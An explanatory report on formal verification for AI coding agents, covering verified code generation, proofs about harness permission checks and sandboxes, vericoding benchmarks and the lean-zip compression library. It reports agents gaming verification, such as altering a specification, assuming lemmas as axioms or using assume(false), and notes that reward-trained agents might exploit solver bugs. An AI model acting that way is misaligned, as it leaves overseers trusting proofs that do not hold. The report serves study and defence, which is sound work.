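# Formal verification and AI coding agents: proving the code an agent writes or proving parts of the agent

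## What can be proved: the agent's code or the agent's machinery

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program, or a precise description of one, does what its designers require. A computer checks the proof step by step. A proof covers every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone chose to run. Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of a verification company, said in Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* (2026) that testing and scanning tools find plenty of faults, but "you're never quite sure" that they have found them all.

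A coding agent is a language model that writes software by reading files, running commands and acting on the results in a loop. Proofs can cover the code the agent writes or parts of the agent itself. In the first case, the agent writes programs together with machine-checked proofs, which researchers call verified code generation or vericoding. In the second, people prove properties of the ordinary software around the language model, such as the code that checks permissions. A part of the agent with such a proof is a verified component.

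The rest of this report uses one example, in which a developer at a bank asks an agent to write a function that transfers money between accounts and forbids it to delete anything outside its project folder. The function might lose money. Even if the function is correct, the agent might delete a neighbouring folder of photographs while tidying up. Ruling out both failures takes two proofs, one about the function and one about what the agent can delete, because neither proof covers the other failure.

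### The parts of a coding agent

The language model is a trained neural network that takes in text and returns text. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) says "it never acts on its own". The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it information, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions.

A harness can be small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a teaching agent called Ark, which has 1,471 lines of Python and an 18-line main loop. On each pass, the loop sends the standing instructions, the task and a record of earlier steps to the language model, which keeps no memory between requests. If the reply names a tool, such as reading a file or running the tests, the harness runs the tool and adds the output to the record. If the reply is "finish", the loop ends. So when the model in the bank's agent replies with a request to delete a folder,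 the folder stays in place unless the harness carries out the request.

Ark has five tools. Commercial agents can do far more. Claude Code, for example, can run any command that its user could run from the terminal, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. This is why a permission check sits between the agent's request and the action. Many harnesses prompt the user before the agent touches a path outside the working directory or runs a command that is not on an approved list. Claude Code can do this too, but it usually starts in a mode that sends most actions to a classifier, a learned model that blocks the ones it rates as risky. People can prove things about a policy engine, a component that decides by fixed rules whether to allow an action, but a learned classifier has no such rules to reason about.

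An agent may also have a sandbox below the permission check, an isolated environment that limits what a running command can reach or change. The operating system enforces these limits, so a command that gets past the permission check is still restricted. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Anthropic's documentation says it covers only shell commands and the processes they start, so the agent's file-editing tools run outside it.

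Harnesses differ considerably in how they restrict agents. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares five and lists a cross-platform sandbox for OpenAI's Codex but no run-time sandbox for OpenCode, whose permission checks are embedded directly in the agent logic. Checks scattered through a program are harder to verify than a small engine with one entry point.

Verified code generation applies to the files the agent writes to the project folder, in this example the transfer function. Component proofs cover the permission check and the loop that passes requests to tools. Developers could in principle verify a sandbox too, but today's production sandboxes rely on audits and testing. Neither approach proves anything about the language model.

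### A specification for the transfer function

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program or component must do. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, the developer could write this one, where `b` holds the balances before the transfer and `b'` the balances after it:

```
method Transfer(b: map<Account, int>, s: Account, t: Account, m: int)
  returns (b': map<Account, int>)
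  requires s in b && t in b && s != t
  requires 0 < m <= b[s]
  ensures  b'.Keys == b.Keys
  ensures  b'[s] == b[s] - m
  ensures  b'[t] == b[t] + m
  ensures  forall a :: a in b && a != s && a != t ==> b'[a] == b[a]
```

The `requires` lines are the precondition: both accounts exist, they differ, and the payer `s` has enough money. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition: the same accounts still exist, the payer has `m` less, the payee `t` has `m` more, and all other balances are as before. The theorem for generated code always has this form. For every input x that meets the precondition P, the output f(x) meets the postcondition Q:

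∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

A small change to the specification can let a wrong program pass. Without the last line, a program could move the money correctly but also empty a third account. If the developer required only that the total stay the same, a function that does nothing would pass, and the specification would be vacuous.

The condition `s != t` hides a worse problem. The obvious one-line program subtracts `m` from the old balance of `s`, then sets `t` to its own old balance plus `m`. This meets the specification, but if `s` and `t` are the same account, a transfer of 30 from a balance of 100 leaves 130. The proof is still correct because the precondition excludes that input. Dafny enforces preconditions when other Dafny code calls the function, but not when unverified code such as a web page does, so the bank can still lose money through a verified function.

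What must be proved also depends on the language. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, while Verus, a prover for Rust programs, works with fixed-width integers, as *AlgoVeri* (2026) notes. A Verus version would also need a condition that the payee's new balance fits in the integer type.

Real specifications are longer than this. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) wrote the specifications for a small SAT solver (a program that decides whether some assignment makes a logical formula true) and left nearly all the code and all the proofs to an agent. The main invariant, a condition the program must maintain as it runs, took about 50 lines, and Spiwack, who has a doctorate in this area, got it wrong at first.

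### Proof, proof checker and trusted base

A proof is a chain of logical steps from the definition of the program to the theorem. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Leroy showed in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that the same reasoning applies to compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. Pairing an untrusted compiler with a verified checker gives as strong a guarantee as verifying the compiler itself. An unreliable language model can therefore still be used to write proofs.

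The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in practice. For his verified compiler, CompCert, Leroy listed the formal definitions of the source and target languages, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turned the verified text into a running program, and the proof assistant. He thought the proof assistant was probably the least worrying of these. He considered the most delicate issue to be whether the formal definitions match the language that programmers actually use.

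When an agent writes the proof, the statement of the theorem also needs protection from changes. Spiwack reports that the agent altered his specification and assumed lemmas (intermediate results) as axioms instead of proving them. A checker will accept a proof that uses such axioms, because each step follows logically. A person still has to read the theorem the agent proved and the axioms it assumed.

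### A specification for the ban on deletions

An agent acts many times, and the developer cannot list in advance what it will try. The rule about deletions therefore has to cover sequences of actions:

```
Let R be the project folder.
For every n and every sequence of proposed actions a1, a2, ..., an:
    for every i from 1 to n:
        if the harness carries out delete(p) at step i,
        then real(p) lies inside R.
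```

Here real(p) is the location that the path p leads to after the computer has followed every `..` and every symbolic link (a file that points to another location). A check on only the text of the path would accept `/home/ana/bank/../photos` because it begins with `/home/ana/bank`, even though it leads to `/home/ana/photos`.

The general theorem for a component is that, for every sequence of actions the language model might propose, the actions the harness carries out stay within the rules. There are infinitely many such sequences, but it is enough to prove that the harness starts in a safe state and that, from any safe state, handling any proposed action breaks no rule and leaves the harness in a safe state. For the ban on deletions, the second fact depends on a few lines of code that compute real(p), compare it with R and refuse the deletion if real(p) lies outside R.

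Because the theorem holds for "whatever action comes next", it doesn't depend on how the language model works. It covers every sequence of actions, whether the model is helpful, deceptive, or following malicious instructions hidden in a file it has read, and it stays true when a developer swaps in a stronger model. Proving that the model itself never proposes a bad deletion would require reasoning about billions of learned numbers and every text the model might read, which nobody knows how to do.

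*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives such a proof in Dafny. It represents the language model as a method with no body, specified only to return a value of type "action", so the proof must hold for every such value. The target is PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents, with an interface of four kinds of action. The rules restrict reads to the workspace folder and tool calls to an approved list, and they limit the number of steps. Moon and Varshney first proved that a simple abstract machine obeys the rules. They then showed that every step of a more detailed machine matches a step of the abstract one under the same action, so the detailed machine obeys the rules too. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

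The idea is older than language models. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, verified an operating system kernel and treated the programs running on it as arbitrary changes to the memory they can reach. The proof therefore covers all user behaviours, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious". *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that an agent may attempt anything, and surrounds it with a reference monitor, a component that every action must pass through and that the agent cannot alter.

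This generality requires what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that every effect on the outside world must pass through the verified interface. The bank's agent needs to run tests, and a test file can contain a line that deletes the photographs. If the harness receives only the action "run the tests", the photographs can be deleted without violating the theorem about delete(p). Moon and Varshney concede that an interface with a general shell command "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the guarantee is then only as strong as whatever controls the shell. In Claude Code, shell commands, file tools and user-configured hooks all reach the disk by different paths, and a proof about one doesn't cover the others. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend a sandbox underneath, but they point out that nobody has proved the sandboxes either. Many sandboxes depend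 on the Linux kernel, where a recently disclosed flaw had existed for almost ten years.

A harness that refuses every action also satisfies the theorem. Leroy similarly notes that a compiler that always reports an error counts as verified, even though it is useless. Testing is needed to determine whether a verified component still lets the agent do its job.

### Automatic provers, interactive provers and model checkers

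Dafny, Verus and SPARK (a subset of the language Ada with its own prover) are automatic provers. They translate the program and its specification into logical formulas and pass these to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For the transfer function, the solver looks for balances, accounts and an amount that meet the precondition but lead to a result that breaks the postcondition. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such values exist, and the prover accepts the function. The human or agent writes the specification and some hints, such as a condition that holds on every pass through a loop, and the solver completes the proof automatically.

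The weak point is the solver's answer of "unsatisfiable", which comes with nothing to inspect, whereas anyone can check a counterexample. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, notes that Verus relies on the solver z3, which has had dozens of bugs that could make it accept something false, and on the translation into z3's input language. Philipp's project found more cases in which z3 wrongly reports "unsatisfiable". An accidental bug of that kind will rarely coincide with an accidental error in a program. Such bugs are a bigger worry when the program was written by an agent trained with rewards for passing the verifier, because exploiting a bug is one way to pass.

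Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle/HOL are interactive provers. The user writes the proof as a series of steps, the tool shows what remains to be proved after each one, and a small kernel checks the finished proof. This takes more work than using a more automatic tool such as Dafny, but the code that must be trusted is small, which *AlgoVeri* gives as a reason to keep working on Lean. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) adds that a language model can do more with a list of remaining goals than with a solver's report that it failed.

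Model checking is a different method. TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. Its model checker, TLC, visits every state that a finite version of the system can reach and, if one breaks a rule, prints the steps that led there. Suppose someone describes the bank's harness in TLA+ with three folders, one symbolic link and a second process running alongside. TLC would try every order of events and could find a real flaw that is easy to miss by hand, in which the second process redirects the link after the harness has checked the path but before it deletes the file.

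However, the result covers only three folders, while a proof in Dafny or Lean can hold for any number. TLC also checks a formal model, a mathematical description of the harness, and the running code may differ from it. Agreement between the model and the code is called conformance. Proofs can have the same limitation. Moon and Varshney's theorem is about a formal model of PocketFlow, and they state that no proof extends to the running Python code.

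### From seL4 to coding agents

Two projects from the 2000s showed that serious software could be formally verified. One was the seL4 microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of C. Klein and colleagues needed about 200,000 lines of Isabelle and some 20 person-years for the proof, with 11 of those years spent on seL4 itself and most of the rest on tools and libraries. They assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the start-up code were correct. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144, many of them typing errors, and often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

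CompCert, Leroy's C compiler, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, three quarters of which were the correctness proof. Independent testers later spent six years of processor time looking for cases where compilers produce wrong code. In a passage the seL4 project quotes, they report that CompCert was the only compiler they tested in which they could find no such cases.

Few other software projects have been formally verified. In *Prediction* (8 December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann wrote that seL4 required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work for each line of the kernel, and concluded that for most software, bugs cost less than proofs. He predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. He argued that language models were getting good at writing proofs, which would make verification cheaper, and were producing more code than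 people wanted to review, which would increase demand for it. Hallucinations would do no harm, he argued, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the agent has to try again. He expected the specification to become the hard part.

His point about made-up proofs assumes that a small program checks them, which fairly describes Lean, Rocq and Isabelle but is less accurate for provers that trust a large solver.

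In 2026, agents began to write whole verified programs, as well as proofs about software already in wide use, while people reviewed little beyond the specifications. Spiwack judged that the proofs took noticeably less effort than before, though he would still have finished his program sooner without them. Researchers also proved properties of the agents' own machinery that year. Moon and Varshney's work was, to their knowledge, the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

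## Benchmarks of programs written together with their proofs

Spiwack's SAT solver was one program, written under the supervision of an expert in the field. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often a language model can write a program and its proof. A benchmark is a set of tasks, each with a specification, and the score is the share of tasks for which a prover accepts the model's answer.

### The generate, check and repair loop

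Most of these benchmarks use the same procedure, which *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives in a few lines of pseudocode. A script sends the model the specification, with gaps for the code and proof. The model fills the gaps with code and the hints the prover needs. In Dafny, these are mainly lemmas and loop invariants (conditions that hold before and after every pass through a loop). The script puts the answer back into the original file, so the model can't change the specification. It also searches the answer for known ways of cheating, such as `assume(false)`, which makes everything provable. Then it runs the prover. If the prover accepts the file, the task counts as solved. Otherwise, the script sends the error messages to the model, which repairs its answer and resubmits.

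Suppose the task is to find the largest element of an array. A model's first attempt in Dafny might look like this:

```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures  forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures  exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k <= i ==> a[k] <= m
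  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The two `ensures` lines require that no element is larger than `m` and that `m` is in the array. The loop can run any number of times, so Dafny checks that each invariant holds when the loop starts and that one more pass preserves it. After the loop, Dafny can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop has ended.

The second invariant is false because it covers `a[i]`, which the loop hasn't processed yet. For the array [3, 7], the loop starts with `m` = 3 and `i` = 1, so the invariant requires 7 ≤ 3. Dafny reports that it can't prove the invariant on entry to the loop, and the model changes `k <= i` to `k < i`.

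Now both invariants hold, but Dafny can't prove the second `ensures` line. The invariants are too weak: they would still be true if `m` were 1,000, which isn't in the array. So the model adds a third invariant, and Dafny accepts the file:

```
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
```

The executable code was correct from the start, and both repairs were to the proof. This is common. Bursuc and colleagues found that models write implementations easily but have more trouble with invariants and proof steps.

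### The 2025 starting point

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. They drew on older benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries, and used language models to translate many tasks from one language to another. For most tasks, models had five attempts. The reported success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The journal version is Chiosa, Bursuc and colleagues (2026), *A Benchmark for Vericoding*.

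Those rates count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. Among single models, Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny, solving 67.5% of the tasks, and GPT-5 did best in Verus (30.9%) and Lean (17.9%).

The three rates come from different sets of tasks, so they don't rank the languages. The Lean rate excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, which Bursuc and colleagues report separately. The nine models together solved 42% of those. The Lean rate does include 603 tasks from the documentation of NumPy, a numerical library. In Lean, these tasks relied on a feature so new that models had seen few examples of it. The nine models solved 7.6% of them, compared with 77.9% of the NumPy tasks in Dafny.

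Translating a task between languages sometimes weakened its specification, so success on the same task might mean a full proof of correctness in one language and a much easier proof in another. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful answers by hand, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations.

They also reran DafnyBench, an older set of 782 Dafny programs, and reported a rise from 68% to 96% in just over a year. In DafnyBench, the program already exists and the model only has to supply the missing hints. The 68% was the score of Claude 3 Opus alone in June 2024, whereas the 96% again pools several models. The best single model reached 89%, so the rise between single models is 21 points. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that covers the same rerun, describes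 this as progress on localized proof repair, which is a narrower skill than writing a verified program.

### The same 77 algorithms in three languages

*AlgoVeri* allows a fairer comparison across Dafny, Verus and Lean because experts wrote specifications for its 77 textbook algorithms that have the same meaning in all three languages. The tasks are also harder than most earlier ones. For example, to verify insertion into a red-black tree, a model must show that the whole tree stays balanced, which it can't do by looking at a few lines in isolation. After the prover accepted a program, a language model judged whether the program used the algorithm named in the task.

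| Benchmark and model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| *AlgoVeri*, Gemini 3 Flash, 15 repair rounds | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| *AlgoVeri*, GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 repair rounds | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Dafny still comes first by a wide margin. The order of the other two depends on the model, since GPT-5.3 Codex did equally well in both. The specifications may also put Lean at a disadvantage, because keeping them identical across the languages meant avoiding the recursive definitions that are natural in Lean.

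Dafny accepted 55.8% of Gemini's programs, but only 40.3% also passed the judge's check. Some of the rejected programs cheated, for example by assuming a contradiction. Others used a simpler algorithm, such as a union-find structure (which tracks which items belong to the same group) without the shortcut that makes it fast. Those programs met their specifications, which didn't cover speed.

Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds of repair. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, stopped improving after about three rounds, and repairing an answer worked no better for it than starting afresh. The errors also differed by language. In Dafny, Gemini soon fixed its syntax errors and could work on the logic. In Verus, which adds its own notation to Rust's, syntax and type errors continued through all 15 rounds. In Lean, Gemini often cited lemmas that don't exist.

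The Lean results in the table are already out of date. *Eureka* (2026), published in November, lists a score of 62.3% on AlgoVeri for Goedel-Code-Prover, a model trained for this kind of proof, although another model supplied the implementations. It also compares results on Verina, a set of 189 small Lean tasks. General-purpose models proved 10.6% to 19.6% of these with 128 tries per task, while four agent systems that revise their work using Lean's feedback each proved at least 84.7%. The systems had different budgets, so the exact size of the gap means little, but the gap is large enough to matter.

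Hard problems remain in Dafny as well. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that uses the prover's messages to repair its programs. The agent produced verified solutions to only 28% of the hardest problems in a set taken from programming competitions.

### Aria: every lemma in four sets of proofs

In July 2026, Kan, Kan and Ertel reported in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that a system called Aria proved every lemma they gave it. Aria is a layer of checks around an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. It gives the agent a whole lemma and lets the agent decide how to prove it, whereas earlier systems made the model follow a fixed proof strategy.

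Kan and colleagues deleted the existing proofs from the three Rocq collections they tested and kept the lemma statements. The agent therefore wrote only proofs, not programs or specifications. It had no network access or version history in which to look up the original proofs.

After each attempt, Aria runs Rocq on the file. If a step fails, the agent receives the line number, the error and the remaining goal. Suppose the agent is proving that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", and its last step uses a proof of P where a proof of Q is required. The feedback identifies that step and shows that Q still has to be proved. The agent can retry up to 30 times in the same conversation, so it can see its earlier attempts. Aria stops any proof step that runs for more than five minutes and rejects the file if the agent has removed or changed a lemma.

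The largest collection was the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. Experts can spend days on one of its lemmas. Aria proved all 4,257, 79% of them on the first attempt and the rest after up to 28 retries. The run took about 380 hours of model time. Aria also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries, 72 for an unfinished Lean version of Iris, and all 318 in reglang, a library about regular languages. Earlier language-model provers had proved only about one in eight of the reglang lemmas.

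Iris is public, so Opus 4.7 may have seen the original proofs in training. Kan and colleagues respond that Aria's proofs differ from the published ones, except in trivial one-line cases. For the 72 Lean lemmas, there were no Lean proofs to copy, although Rocq proofs of the corresponding results exist.

A more important limitation is that experts had already done much of the work by choosing the definitions and breaking each library into lemmas that follow from one another. Kan and colleagues' results suggest how much the breakdown into lemmas helps. The Lean version of three Iris files has 72 small lemmas where the Rocq version has 49 larger ones, and the agent's first-attempt success rate was 90.3% in Lean and 75.5% in Rocq.

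### A processor interpreter in Rocq

Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, gave their agent a project with no such preparation. The agent, which again used Claude Opus 4.7, had to build an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor design, starting from the text of the manual.

Rocq functions can't read files or print results, so the agent wrote the logic of the instructions in Rocq and left input and output to a small C++ program. For each instruction, it wrote a function, the properties the function must have and their proofs. The properties of the jump instruction JALR, for instance, cover the return address, the next position in the program and everything the jump must leave unchanged, just as a line in the bank's transfer function protects everyone else's balance.

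The agent finished within 30 minutes. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them properties and proofs, and a translation tool turned the Rocq into 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed all 265 tests that the model wrote for it, and it did not crash in 12 hours of testing on automatically generated inputs.

Nobody reviewed the properties, so the proofs show only that the interpreter meets the agent's own reading of the manual. The trusted base also includes the tool that translates Rocq into C++. The 88 lines of C++ for input and output have no proof.

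Fang and Xiong then repeated the task with Dafny. In 30 minutes the agent wrote 2,070 lines but never got the complete program to verify. They attribute this to the difference in feedback. When Dafny's solver timed out, it gave no useful information about the cause, so the agent tried one variation after another and hit more timeouts. In Rocq, the agent could see exactly which goal was left after a proof failed.

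### Why the ranking of languages changed

This result reverses the earlier ranking, in which Dafny was far ahead of Lean, an interactive prover like Rocq. The difference between the tests may explain the reversal. On a short function with few attempts, Dafny has a large advantage because its solver fills in most of the proof. On a larger program, the solver times out more often, and an agent that can keep trying benefits more from the remaining goals that an interactive prover displays. Bursuc and colleagues had already suspected that their setup put Lean at a disadvantage, because a person writing a Lean proof sees the proof state constantly, while their models received it five times per task.

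Still, Fang and Xiong ran the agent only once in each language. The agent also wrote its own properties both times, so the proofs it attempted may not have been equally difficult.

Later work in Dafny also suggests that timeouts are solvable. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) verified 37 complex algorithms with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. One was the Hopcroft–Tarjan triconnectivity test, which checks whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices. To their knowledge, it had no earlier machine-checked proof. The verification took 9,731 lines of Dafny and 370 lemmas, and was finished 14 days after the first specification. A person approved each specification and stepped in when the agent's approach wasn't working, so the process, unlike Fang and Xiong's, was not fully automatic.

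Their agent had tools that supplied the feedback Dafny lacks. Before attempting a proof, it ran a Python version of the algorithm on random inputs to look for false invariants, like `k <= i` in the array example. It also altered the program's state slightly to find invariants that were true but too weak. When the solver timed out, other tools located the slow steps. Timeouts often happened because the solver had too many definitions to consider at once. One algorithm's main method had 36 timeouts, which all disappeared after the agent hid every definition the method didn't need and moved the reasoning into separate lemmas. No technique of this kind resolved seven of the failures, and in each case the statement to be proved turned out to be false.

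Taken together, these studies make a better case for giving agents informative feedback than for choosing Rocq over Dafny.

### From single functions to ordinary software

Most benchmark tasks are very unlike the software that coding agents usually work on. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) describes Verina and VeriBench, another Lean benchmark, as "the easy end of software verification". Each task is one small function that computes a result without changing anything else.

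Amrollahi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write each Verina function and then try up to 50 times to prove it correct. If that failed, the model had up to 50 tries to prove the function wrong. It proved 29 of 189 functions correct and none wrong. Another 113 passed every test but had no proof either way. The researchers accept that most of these were probably correct, and later agent results on Verina suggest that a better search would have found many of the missing proofs.

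To get closer to real software, they wrote Lean specifications for six bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in Python projects. The faulty code had passed its project's tests in each case. One bug was in a function that should list the rearrangements of a sequence that leave no element in its original place. The function compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the original. The old code violates the Lean specification, and the fixed code satisfies it.

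These specifications had a median length of only 28 lines, but each covered just the property that the bug broke. For example, a rearrangement function that rejected every candidate would also satisfy its specification. The six were also the clearest of about twenty attempts. Amrollahi and colleagues say that the main thing missing is infrastructure for code that spans several files, changes stored data or runs concurrently.

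*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on programs that span several files. The benchmark consists of 43 real software projects converted into Lean, with 2,705 specifications that people had reviewed. Agents had 90 minutes to write all the code and proofs. GPT-5.5 on its highest reasoning setting proved 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 came second with eight completed projects, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. The benchmark includes few concurrent programs because they are hard to convert into Lean projects of a manageable size.

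An agent can do well on single specifications and still fail to finish a project because the hardest specifications depend on each other. In GPT-5.5's unfinished projects, the remaining specifications usually needed the same few invariants, which the agent hadn't found. Nearly all the completed projects had lemmas that served several specifications. Agents also tended to settle on their code early and then struggle with the proofs, when rewriting the code might have made the proofs easier. In five runs, an agent chose a simpler, slower algorithm than the original and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it had to use the original code.

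Ye and colleagues supplied the specifications, but developers normally report bugs in a few paragraphs of English. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation using 500 SWE-bench issues, whose fixes change two functions and 14 lines on average. For each issue, Ma and colleagues prepared a formal specification and a verified version of the fix. The proofs cover a translation of the fix into the prover's language rather than the project's code itself, and they rely on assumptions about the existing functions the fix calls. To check that the translation and assumptions matched the real code, Ma and colleagues used testing and language-model reviewers.

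Working from the English alone, Claude Opus 4.8 produced patches that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. Language-model reviewers then searched for inputs on which these patches behaved differently from the official fix. After this review, 58.2% of the issues still had an acceptable patch.

Giving the model a correct formal specification raised the pass rate on the hidden tests to 95.1%, averaged over three provers. Telling the model only where to make the change raised the rate to 88.2%, so part of the gain came from that information. When the model had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, the rate was between 83.8% and 85.6%, about the same as the starting rate. Reviewers accepted only 56% of the specifications that the model wrote from an issue. The rejected specifications were usually right about the functions they covered but left out others that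 the fix also needed to change.

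## lean-zip: a compression library written and proved by agents

A compression library is easier to specify than most software because its main requirement is simply that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert the C compression library zlib to Lean and prove that the Lean version, called lean-zip, meets this requirement.

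In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports that Claude worked with little human guidance, no special training in theorem proving and no purpose-built tools. Claude first wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format and ran zlib's existing tests on it. Then it stated the main properties as theorems and proved them. A faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one, was still in progress in February. De Moura gives no figures for time or cost. He mentions one agent, while a later tester of the library counts ten.

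### The round-trip theorem

zlib's compression method, DEFLATE, replaces repeated text with references to earlier text and gives common symbols shorter codes. In "banana banana", for example, the second word can become an instruction to go back seven bytes and copy six. An error in one of these references would corrupt the file, so the proof has to show that the decompressor always undoes what the compressor did. In symbols, the main theorem is:

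∀d, ℓ. size(d) < 2³⁰ ⇒ decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d)

Here d is any sequence of bytes, ℓ is the compression level, and "ok" means the decompressor finished without an error. The format does not require the limit of 2³⁰ bytes (one gigabyte). Lean must verify that a recursive function will stop, and programmers often ensure this with "fuel", a counter that falls with each call and stops the function at zero. The agent chose a size limit that let it prove the fuel would not run out before the function finished. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

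The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the input, so it would hold even if both functions returned their input unchanged. zlib's tests rule that out. The theorem also sets no limit on running time or memory.

For security, the bigger omission is that the theorem covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced. A file from the internet may come from another program or from an attacker who chose every byte, and the theorem doesn't restrict what the decompressor does with such a file.

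### The fuzzing test

In April 2026, Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to look for crashes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes the test. Gopinathan removed the theorems, specifications, documentation and an option to call the original C library, then gave the rest to a Claude agent. Gopinathan didn't tell the agent that the code had proofs, out of worry that it might give up early.

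The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, covering compression, two kinds of decompression and three kinds of archive extraction. The agent also wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities, and used tools that detect memory errors which don't cause an immediate crash. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere.

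One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on for tasks such as reserving memory. To make an array for n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, the first 24 of which hold information about the array. The computer does this addition with 64-bit numbers, so a total of 2⁶⁴ wraps around to 0, like a car's odometer. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits, the result is:

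24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then reads the file as if there were room for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The data starts after the 24 bytes of array information, so even its first byte lands outside the reserved memory. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header can trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

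The other bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, the code that reads ZIP headers and extracts files. A header can list a compressed size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) even when the file is tiny. The parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the file's real size, and the program crashed. The standard `unzip` program rejects such a file.

The specification didn't cover the crash, because the archive parser had no theorems and nobody had stated that it must check sizes. Trying to prove that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains would have exposed the missing check. Adding the check would also have kept the huge size from reaching the runtime, but other Lean programs could still have triggered the overflow.

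The overflow is in the trusted base. Lean's logic treats an array as a sequence of bytes, and proofs about lean-zip assume that the runtime implements this correctly, so proving more theorems about compression would not have revealed the faulty addition. Proofs about compiled programs can remove the compiler from the trusted base, but lean-zip's theorems are about its Lean source.

The absence of memory errors in the application code is impressive, but the round-trip theorem contributed little to it. Claude called the code "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed" and attributed this to Lean's type system, which also protects Lean programs without theorems. The theorem rules out a different error, in which the program runs normally but returns the wrong data.

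### How to check an agent's proof

People who use lean-zip don't need to trust Claude if they check its proofs carefully. Building the project without errors isn't enough. A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file. They usually automate parts of a proof, but a malicious one could delete files or interfere with Lean itself, so users should build the project in a sandbox.

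In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes taking this precaution with Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician's own machine ran out of memory, but the proof compiled on one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The reviewer should then look for gaps in the proof. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, which lets a file compile with a step missing. A text search finds the obvious cases, but the command `#print axioms` is more reliable because it covers every lemma the theorem depends on. Its output includes `sorryAx` if any of them has a placeholder. It also lists any lemmas that an agent has assumed as axioms, as Spiwack's agent did.

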